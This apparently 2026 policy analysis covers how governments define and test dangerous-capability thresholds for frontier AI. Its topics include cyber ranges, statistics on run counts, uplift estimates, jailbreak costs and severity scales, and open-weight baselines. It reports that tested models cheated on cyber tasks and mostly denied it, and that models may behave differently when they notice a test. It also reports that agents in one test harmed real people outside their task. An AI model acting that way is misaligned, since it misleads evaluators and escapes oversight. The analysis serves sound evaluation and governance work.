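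Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and CB-2 covers help with new ones, so they differ in the kind of weapon and the scale of harm it could do. Neither threshold is useful for settling a dispute about a model's cyber skills.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names categories of systemic risk and leaves each company to define its own levels within them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber category as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That phrase mainly concerns people who couldn't previously carry out such attacks, since lower barriers matter most to them. It doesn't define how much lowering counts as significant, so two companies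 could both follow the Code and set different thresholds.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. New York's legislature first set the casualty threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 people, and amendments then brought the law closer to California's.

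The California definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that anyone could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Under that rule, Anthropic could have defended Fable by showing that a textbook contained similar information, but not by showing that Kimi gave the same answers.

| Part | Executive Order 14409, public text | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | California's catastrophic risk |
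|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new attacks on hardened targets | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, escape from control |
| Actor | Not stated | The model, acting without human guidance | Any user, or the model itself |
| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | Excludes information available from non-AI sources |
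| Size of harm | Not stated | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Test | Classified | OpenAI's own evaluations and expert opinion | None |
| Pass mark | Classified | No number | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| Margin for error | Not stated | Precautions apply when OpenAI cannot rule the level out | None |

The definitions in the state laws mainly determine what developers must plan for and report. Anthropic has proposed using similar wording to determine whether a model may go on sale. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill under which the federal government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or injure about 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack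 or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The word "could" makes the clause's scope unclear. Almost any capable model could contribute to a billion-dollar attack with some tiny probability, so without a stated probability, readers might take the clause to cover everything or almost nothing. This is a more serious problem than the one TechSpot mocks, which is that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently fall below the cut-off. Any numerical limit has that problem. Laboratory tests also don't measure dollars or deaths, so officials would still need a threshold like OpenAI's, based on tasks that testers can observe, and an argument connecting those tasks to the damage.

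### Fixed and relative thresholds

All the thresholds described so far are fixed at a level of ability or harm, however good other models become. Fixed thresholds are easy to understand, but frontier models come to exceed them. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. If every new model is High, the label no longer helps anyone decide which of them to restrict.

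A relative threshold rises as the models on sale improve. A government could, for example, restrict any model that scores more than 10% above the best one already on general sale. Such a rule includes a baseline, and a restriction under it ends when competitors catch up. However, five releases in a row could each score 10% higher than the one before without being restricted, and the last would score 61% higher than the model they started from. The rule would also reward carelessness, because one reckless release would raise the permitted level for everybody.

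In November 2026 both leading American companies proposed basing capability limits on factors such as safeguards rather than on the frontier. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the authorities be able to block a model's training or use when its abilities exceed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

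Both ideas need a way to measure general ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity together with other measurements, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

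perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. This is the same perplexity it would have if each token were one of four equally likely options.

Perplexity depends on the chosen text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so companies can't easily compare results. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts this difficulty and accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Even a perfect measurement would be a poor reason to withdraw a model from the public, because perplexity, like a count of training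 operations, isn't tied to any harmful task or actor. It's better suited to pacing development, which is what Pachocki proposed it for.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework for legislation would at first cover developers above set levels of computation and of revenue or research spending. The government would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computation criterion with one based on capability. A similar approach to access restrictions would keep the harmful task and the size of harm fixed but update, on a published schedule, the baseline of what an attacker can do without the newest model. Only the baseline would need updating, because it changes every few months, whereas an attack on a power grid is as harmful in 2028 as in 2026.

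### Secret and public thresholds

One reason to keep a threshold secret is to prevent cheating. A developer that hopes to avoid a restriction wants its model to score low, and if it knows the test questions, it can train the model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. The other reason is that publishing the test could help foreign governments and criminals. A detailed test might reveal which attacks American officials fear most, and a realistic simulation of a power company's network might reveal how to attack a real one.

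Companies need to plan, and a developer can't design safeguards to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes "major uncertainty" when the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as PYMNTS reported, that the result was an "almost vibes-based system." Khan belongs to the other political camp, but companies that support restrictions have the same difficulty planning for them.

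Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally. In June an administration official justified acting against Anthropic alone by saying that other companies' models were less capable. That may have been true, but competitors and the public had no threshold to compare the models against, and they still wouldn't if the threshold were classified. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so even people inside the companies would struggle to check.

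Much of this conflict disappears if the criterion is public and the test items are secret. The criterion states in general terms what a model must not enable, for whom, and compared with what. The items are the particular networks, flaws and questions that testers use. Driving tests work this way, since candidates know that they must park safely but not which street they will park on.

The cheating argument applies to the test items. A developer that knew only the criterion would have to make the model worse at the dangerous task in general to lower its score reliably, which is what the government wants. The argument about adversaries is also much weaker against publishing a criterion. OpenAI has published its definition of Critical capability, and foreign intelligence services would already expect Washington to worry about attacks on power stations. The pass mark and baseline are harder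 to publish safely, because exact figures could reveal what the NSA believes attackers can already do, but officials could publish rounded figures.

The agencies have shown that they can write precise public definitions in this field. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on 16 October that defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition excludes an agent that was following an attacker's planted instructions. It governs how companies prepare for and respond to incidents, not who may use a model, but a threshold for cyber capability could be just as specific.

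Someone still needs to check the secret items. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and staff with experience in both AI and cybersecurity. The centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, and the government would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers both manageable. The proposal protects better against influence from companies than against pressure from officials, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

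## Testing whether a model meets the threshold

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have published the most detailed accounts of how governments test a model against a threshold.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers begin by choosing tasks that resemble the harm named in the threshold. The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a small system and retrieves hidden text. These are easy to score, but each covers only a skill or two. *CyScenarioBench*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own mistakes. To test a complete attack, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

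The choice of tasks can change which model looks more dangerous. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with several American ones. On ExploitBench, where a model writes attack code for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of hard capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. If a threshold were defined only as "advanced cyber capabilities", officials could pick whichever result suited them.

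Next, the testers decide whether to leave the safeguards on. CAISI measured the capability of the American models without their usual request filters, though the refusals trained into the models stayed in place. It used the public versions when it measured safeguards. The June dispute was about both Fable's safeguards and its underlying capability, so a single test could not have settled it. To check a model against a capability threshold, testers need to turn the safeguards off, because a jailbreak or a theft of the weights can remove them.

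In UK AISI's tests, the model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it type commands, read the results and try again, using Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The testers also set a budget in tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and that the capped results understate what the models can do. On its ranges it allows 100 million tokens, and the strongest models were still improving when they reached that limit. Because scores depend on the budget, a threshold has to specify the budget as well as the pass mark.

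A model's output is partly random, so the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times and report the share of successes with a margin of error. They also compare the model with people, usually by how long an expert would need for the same task. This comparison is rough. UK AISI, for example, timed real experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

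### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved state of the model in training, finished 6 of 10. For GPT-5.5, the institute first reported 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later 3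 of 10. If a government tests one checkpoint and permits the release of another, its results may not apply to the released model.

The range is an easy target because it has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the database. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

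By the summer, finishing the range was no longer unusual. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that four publicly released American or other closed models had finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to post the weights for download, finished it in 1 of 10 attempts.

UK AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. The model starts without login details and must obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research department's part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed.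 The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Even this network was easier than a real one in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and the testers had disabled one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

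OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the word "hardened", which also needs a definition. UK AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the same model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had no success against "fully hardened" ones. Both findings can be true if the two testers mean different things by the word.

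### How many runs settle the question

If a government set its threshold at finishing The Last Ones in half of all attempts, ten runs would be too few to show that Mythos Preview, which finished in 3, was below the threshold, or that the later version, which finished in 6, was above it.

The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which true success rates fit an observed result. For a success share p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

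[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 3 successes in 10 runs, p is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. With 6 successes it gives about 31% to 83%, so both ranges include 50%.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval | Clearly on one side of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | Yes, below |
| Mythos Preview (April) and GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | No |
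| Later Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | No |
| Best result in the Kimi K3 report, The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 40–89% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | Yes, above |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | Yes, above |

With ten runs, only 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes would put a model clearly above or below the threshold. The two Mythos results also don't prove that the later version was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten runs of each would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because a run that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3.

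The interval excludes 50% when the number of runs, n, is larger than (0.98 ÷ the distance between p and 0.5)². If the success share, p, stayed at 30%, about 25 runs would be enough. At 60%, it would take about 100, and 60 successes in 100 runs give an interval of 50.2% to 69.1%. The observed share also varies by chance, so testers would need nearly 200 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 60% is above 50%. For a model with a true rate of 55%, they would need several hundred.

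The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 200 runs would cost about $34,000. That is little to spend before taking a product away from millions of customers. Time may be a tighter limit than money, since the median run lasted 15 hours, but testers can run many copies at once.

Running a test more times reduces only the error that comes from chance. The router mistake in Zero Energy affected every run in the same way, so a thousand more runs would have repeated it. NIST, which houses CAISI, recommends in its guidance AI 800-3 that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results. This would at least make clear what a published margin of error leaves out.

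A 50% threshold is also more lenient than it sounds. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts falls below it, yet an attacker who can try ten times would get in at least once in 97% of cases, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. Tests on a range without defenders cannot measure whether anyone would notice.

### Benchmark scores and help for real people

All these tests measure what a model does alone. Whether a model meets a threshold about novices, such as one for biological weapons, depends on what people achieve with its help, and high scores are weak evidence of that. UK AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed experts on its written biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience average 38%.

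Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

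Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but a gap of that size could be chance. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work, even where they didn't finish. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

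So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does show a large gap between answering questions and working at a lab bench. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

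The trial provides little evidence about models released in 2026. Its participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Newer models may give fewer wrong answers about which materials to use, a common failure in the trial, and people may have become better at questioning them. Nobody can calculate the effect of these changes from newer models' benchmark scores, because such scores predicted laboratory success poorly in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

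The result is also a poor guide to hacking, where a novice's clumsiness would matter much less. A model cannot handle a pipette for its user, but on the Zero Energy range the models carried out the whole attack themselves. UK AISI has not measured how much they would help a human attacker on that range.

A trial like this is the closest thing to a direct test of a threshold based on novices, but it is slow. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after that work ended. Executive Order 14409 gives the government early access to a model for at most 30 days, so officials who want evidence from trials with people will have to use results from older models or restrict the new one while they wait.

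### What can distort a result

Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without the instructions its developer recommends, the model scored 5 to 10% lower. A foreign intelligence service would spend months finding the right instructions and tools, so a hurried evaluator's results are a lower limit on what such a service could do with the model. UK AISI also describes its Zero Energy results as a lower limit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

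Cheating usually inflates a model's score. In a hacking test, for instance, a model might find the file that contains the answer without breaking into anything. UK AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber tasks and found it in all five, and most of them did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Testers therefore have to read the record of each run as well as the final score. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, made this point to the Associated Press with the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake during the run.

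Models may also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. A simulated network with no real users and no old, forgotten software offers plenty of clues. If a model notices them, it may hold back, which makes its score too low, or behave unusually well, which makes testers think it safer than it is. More realistic tests reduce the problem but can be dangerous. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access took action against real people outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most could resume, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which made them safer but removed a resource that any real attacker would have.

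Some tests become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in UK AISI's shorter suite, so the suite could no longer measure how good it was. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a fixed threshold, but it can't rank the models that have crossed it, which a relative threshold requires.

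A perfect score may also reflect what a model memorized in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws that are already public. The Italian technology blog noze, citing OpenAI's figures in its own *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without the older flaws. Testers can help prevent models from training on the questions by keeping them private, as CAISI and the company Scale AI did with the data for a new chemistry test, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

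The next improvement is probably to add people who actively defend against the attack by detecting and countering it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need such defenders. They accept that this costs much more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill.

### Who can test independently

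The NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so outsiders can't check the number of runs, the budget or whether the models cheated. CAISI's published reports give them much more to examine, including error bars and settings. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without the developer's help by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. When a model runs only on a company's servers, testers depend on the company to switch off the safeguards. CAISI has agreements with several American developers, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that CAISI has no authority to restrict a model.

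The U.S. centre is also small and has become less independent. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre, now renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the centre more money and influence, but it would also make its findings less convincing in a dispute like the one in June, in which the White House was a party.

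UK AISI has more money and a longer record, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. As a foreign body, it has no stake in an American company's dispute with the US government, though it needs AI companies' goodwill to obtain models without safeguards.

Private evaluators bring specialist skills and can work on models before release, but the developer decides what they see. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship and possible conflicts of interest, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Evaluators that hope for more work therefore have a reason to be lenient.

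All these testers rely largely on developers voluntarily giving them access to the most capable closed models. A company that expects a bad result can refuse access, and officials may then learn about a dangerous model only after its release, from a customer or a competitor, as they did with Fable.

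## Judging how much danger public access adds

Officials who have tested a model with its safeguards off know what it can do, but the public would use it with the safeguards on. Criminals also already have other models. A model far above a capability threshold can therefore still add little danger when its developer releases it.

The companies' own policies allow for this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that when a model crosses a threshold, the developer examines it more closely and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

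### From ability to damage

A rough formula for the extra damage attackers do in a month because a model is public is:

extra attack damage = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × H

The risk added by public access is the extra damage expected from attackers minus the damage that defenders would prevent by using the model. The extra damage is N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × H, where N is the number of people who try to use the model for an attack, b is the share of them who get past its safeguards, p₁ is their chance of success with the model, p₀ is their chance with the best alternative, and H is the damage from one successful attack.

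In an invented example, 1,000 people a month try to misuse a model, and 2% of them get past its safeguards. For those who do, the model raises the chance of success from 3% to 8%, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The extra damage is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $5 million, or $5 million a month. Without safeguards, it would be $250 million a month. With the safeguards in place, it would be $1 million a month if a free model already gave the same people a 7% chance. A capability test can help estimate the chance of success with the model, but officials need other evidence for the other numbers.

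The formula assumes that each person makes one attempt. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets attackers do something new, from throughput uplift, which lets them work faster or on a larger scale. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 5% of attempts with either of two models, but can make 40 attempts a month with the newer one and only 2 with the older. The attacker would average two successes a month with the newer model and one every ten months with the older. If a company argues that other models can do the same things as its own, it also has to show that they do them about as quickly and cheaply.

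### What makes a jailbreak serious

Safeguards lower b, and a jailbreak raises it again. The resulting harm depends on what the safeguard was blocking. Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this range of requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that works only within that margin gives the user help that Anthropic considers very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor, and on 30 June it classed every reported jailbreak of Fable as minor.

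The label "minor" fits Amazon's finding awkwardly. In July Anthropic published a list of the uses that Fable's classifiers should block, and classed exploit development as high-risk. Amazon's researchers had obtained code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic defends the label by saying that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration. The label therefore depends on the comparison with other models as well as on the type of request.

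A broad jailbreak is worse than a narrow one partly because a real intrusion has many steps. If a jailbreak unlocks password theft but not movement between machines, the attacker has to do the rest by other means. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also considers whether a jailbreak lasts for one answer, a whole conversation, or a long stretch of autonomous work. Someone who wants the model to run an attack on a network needs the last of these. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable for single exchanges within hours and extended it to autonomous work within days. Few criminals have UK AISI's skills, but a foreign intelligence service might.

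The cost of finding a jailbreak varies enormously between companies. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, companies had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its previous version, which made it hard to compare companies. The nonprofit FAR.AI therefore tested four leading models with the same 1,500 attacks, which combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

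FAR.AI used known techniques, and a more inventive attacker may do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that researchers found in GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's results also came out on 29 July, after Anthropic had added a new classifier to Fable, so they are weak evidence about the safeguards that worried officials in June.

An unreliable jailbreak can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attack breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker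 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the real chance may be higher.

A user who asks for help with a chemical weapon 50 times is easy to notice, and a developer that monitors its service can close the account after the third request. A low success rate for attempts to get past a model's safeguards therefore protects people mainly when someone is monitoring its use. Nobody can monitor use in this way once the model's weights are public.

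The longer a repair takes, the longer the public is exposed. Within 18 days of the June order, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, but a weakness deep in a model's training could take much longer to fix. AI Frontiers says that companies often dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is and set their own deadlines for fixing it, and that most exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable accepts reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for them and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Officials deciding whether to wait for a repair may have to rely mostly on the company's own estimate.

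### A common scale for severity

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners promised on 30 June soon appeared as a draft. Anthropic proposed five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times more serious than the one before. ("CJS" stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Reviewers add up scores for four qualities:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
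- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The capability score falls if the jailbroken model gives many wrong answers that only an expert could tell from the right ones. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if no repair is likely soon, if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another one, or if a single answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

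Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious, because no other tool could. Today any security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour by the same model would score zero for capability gain.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is graded CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Amazon's finding would get that grade on Anthropic's account of it, so a party to the dispute has drafted a scale that gives the disputed jailbreak the lowest possible mark. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that leaves p₁ equal to p₀ adds no damage, but it makes the whole grade depend on who measures the alternatives.

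In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale for the whole industry, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores nearly the same four qualities from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. A zero for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and a three means it gives the user roughly what the model could do without safeguards.

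The two sides in June would have chosen opposite ends of that scale. Anthropic's account implies a zero, while officials believed that the bypass unlocked Mythos-level abilities, which implies a three. A shared scale wouldn't have settled who was right, but it suggests a way they could find out, by testing whether the jailbroken Fable can complete tasks that otherwise only Mythos can do.

The industry scale isn't ready to be used in such a dispute. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Neither scale has a separate score for how likely the developer is to notice an attack in progress. Kumari reports in *Explained* that, in Microsoft's view, an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as whether somebody gained unauthorised access. That works well for an investigation afterwards,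 but officials considering a restriction have to judge the jailbreak before they know its consequences.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to grade the severity of reported jailbreaks through a permanent process. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variations of it and run it on other companies' models. Depending on the severity, the response could be a simple repair, restricting access to users with verified identities, or shutting down public access completely.

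### What attackers could already use

Anthropic said that three other models could find the same flaws as Fable. Kimi K2.7 matters most of the three because its weights are public. The government could have withdrawn the two American models along with Fable, but it could not have recalled the copies of Kimi.

Companies can use each other's models as an excuse not to restrict their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose three companies sell models that are equally useful to criminals. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, yet withdrawing all three might prevent a great deal of harm. A government, unlike any one of the companies, can restrict all three. Officials should therefore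 leave a rival's model out of the baseline if they could restrict it too, and include any model that is already beyond their control.

There is no settled method for choosing the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry.

Independent evidence on Anthropic's comparison is thin, and no independent laboratory appears to have repeated it in public. The security professionals who signed the open letter in June agreed with the comparison but published no tests. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity of the jailbreak "remains contested". The trade publication Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics (*As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*).

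The closest independent evidence is the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a later model than the one in Anthropic's comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome on the test lets attackers run any code they like on the target. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had turned off the closed models' request filters. Kimi K3's score has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark.

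These results partly support each side in the June dispute. An open model could quite plausibly find the simple flaws in Amazon's report. But even a newer open model fell well short of what the best American models could do without their filters, so a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable's underlying ability would have added real danger.

A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on how much of its ability the attacker can use. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive work. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful than Fable, the more capable model, to a criminal who can't get past Fable's safeguards. Withdrawing Fable would barely hinder that criminal. Withdrawing an equally capable model with weak safeguards would do much more good, unless the criminal could switch to another poorly protected one, as FAR.AI warns.

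### How long a restriction can help

Open models improve too, so the benefit of restricting a closed model shrinks over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open models lag by matching them with closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI had previously measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

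Estimates for general ability are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on outside data.

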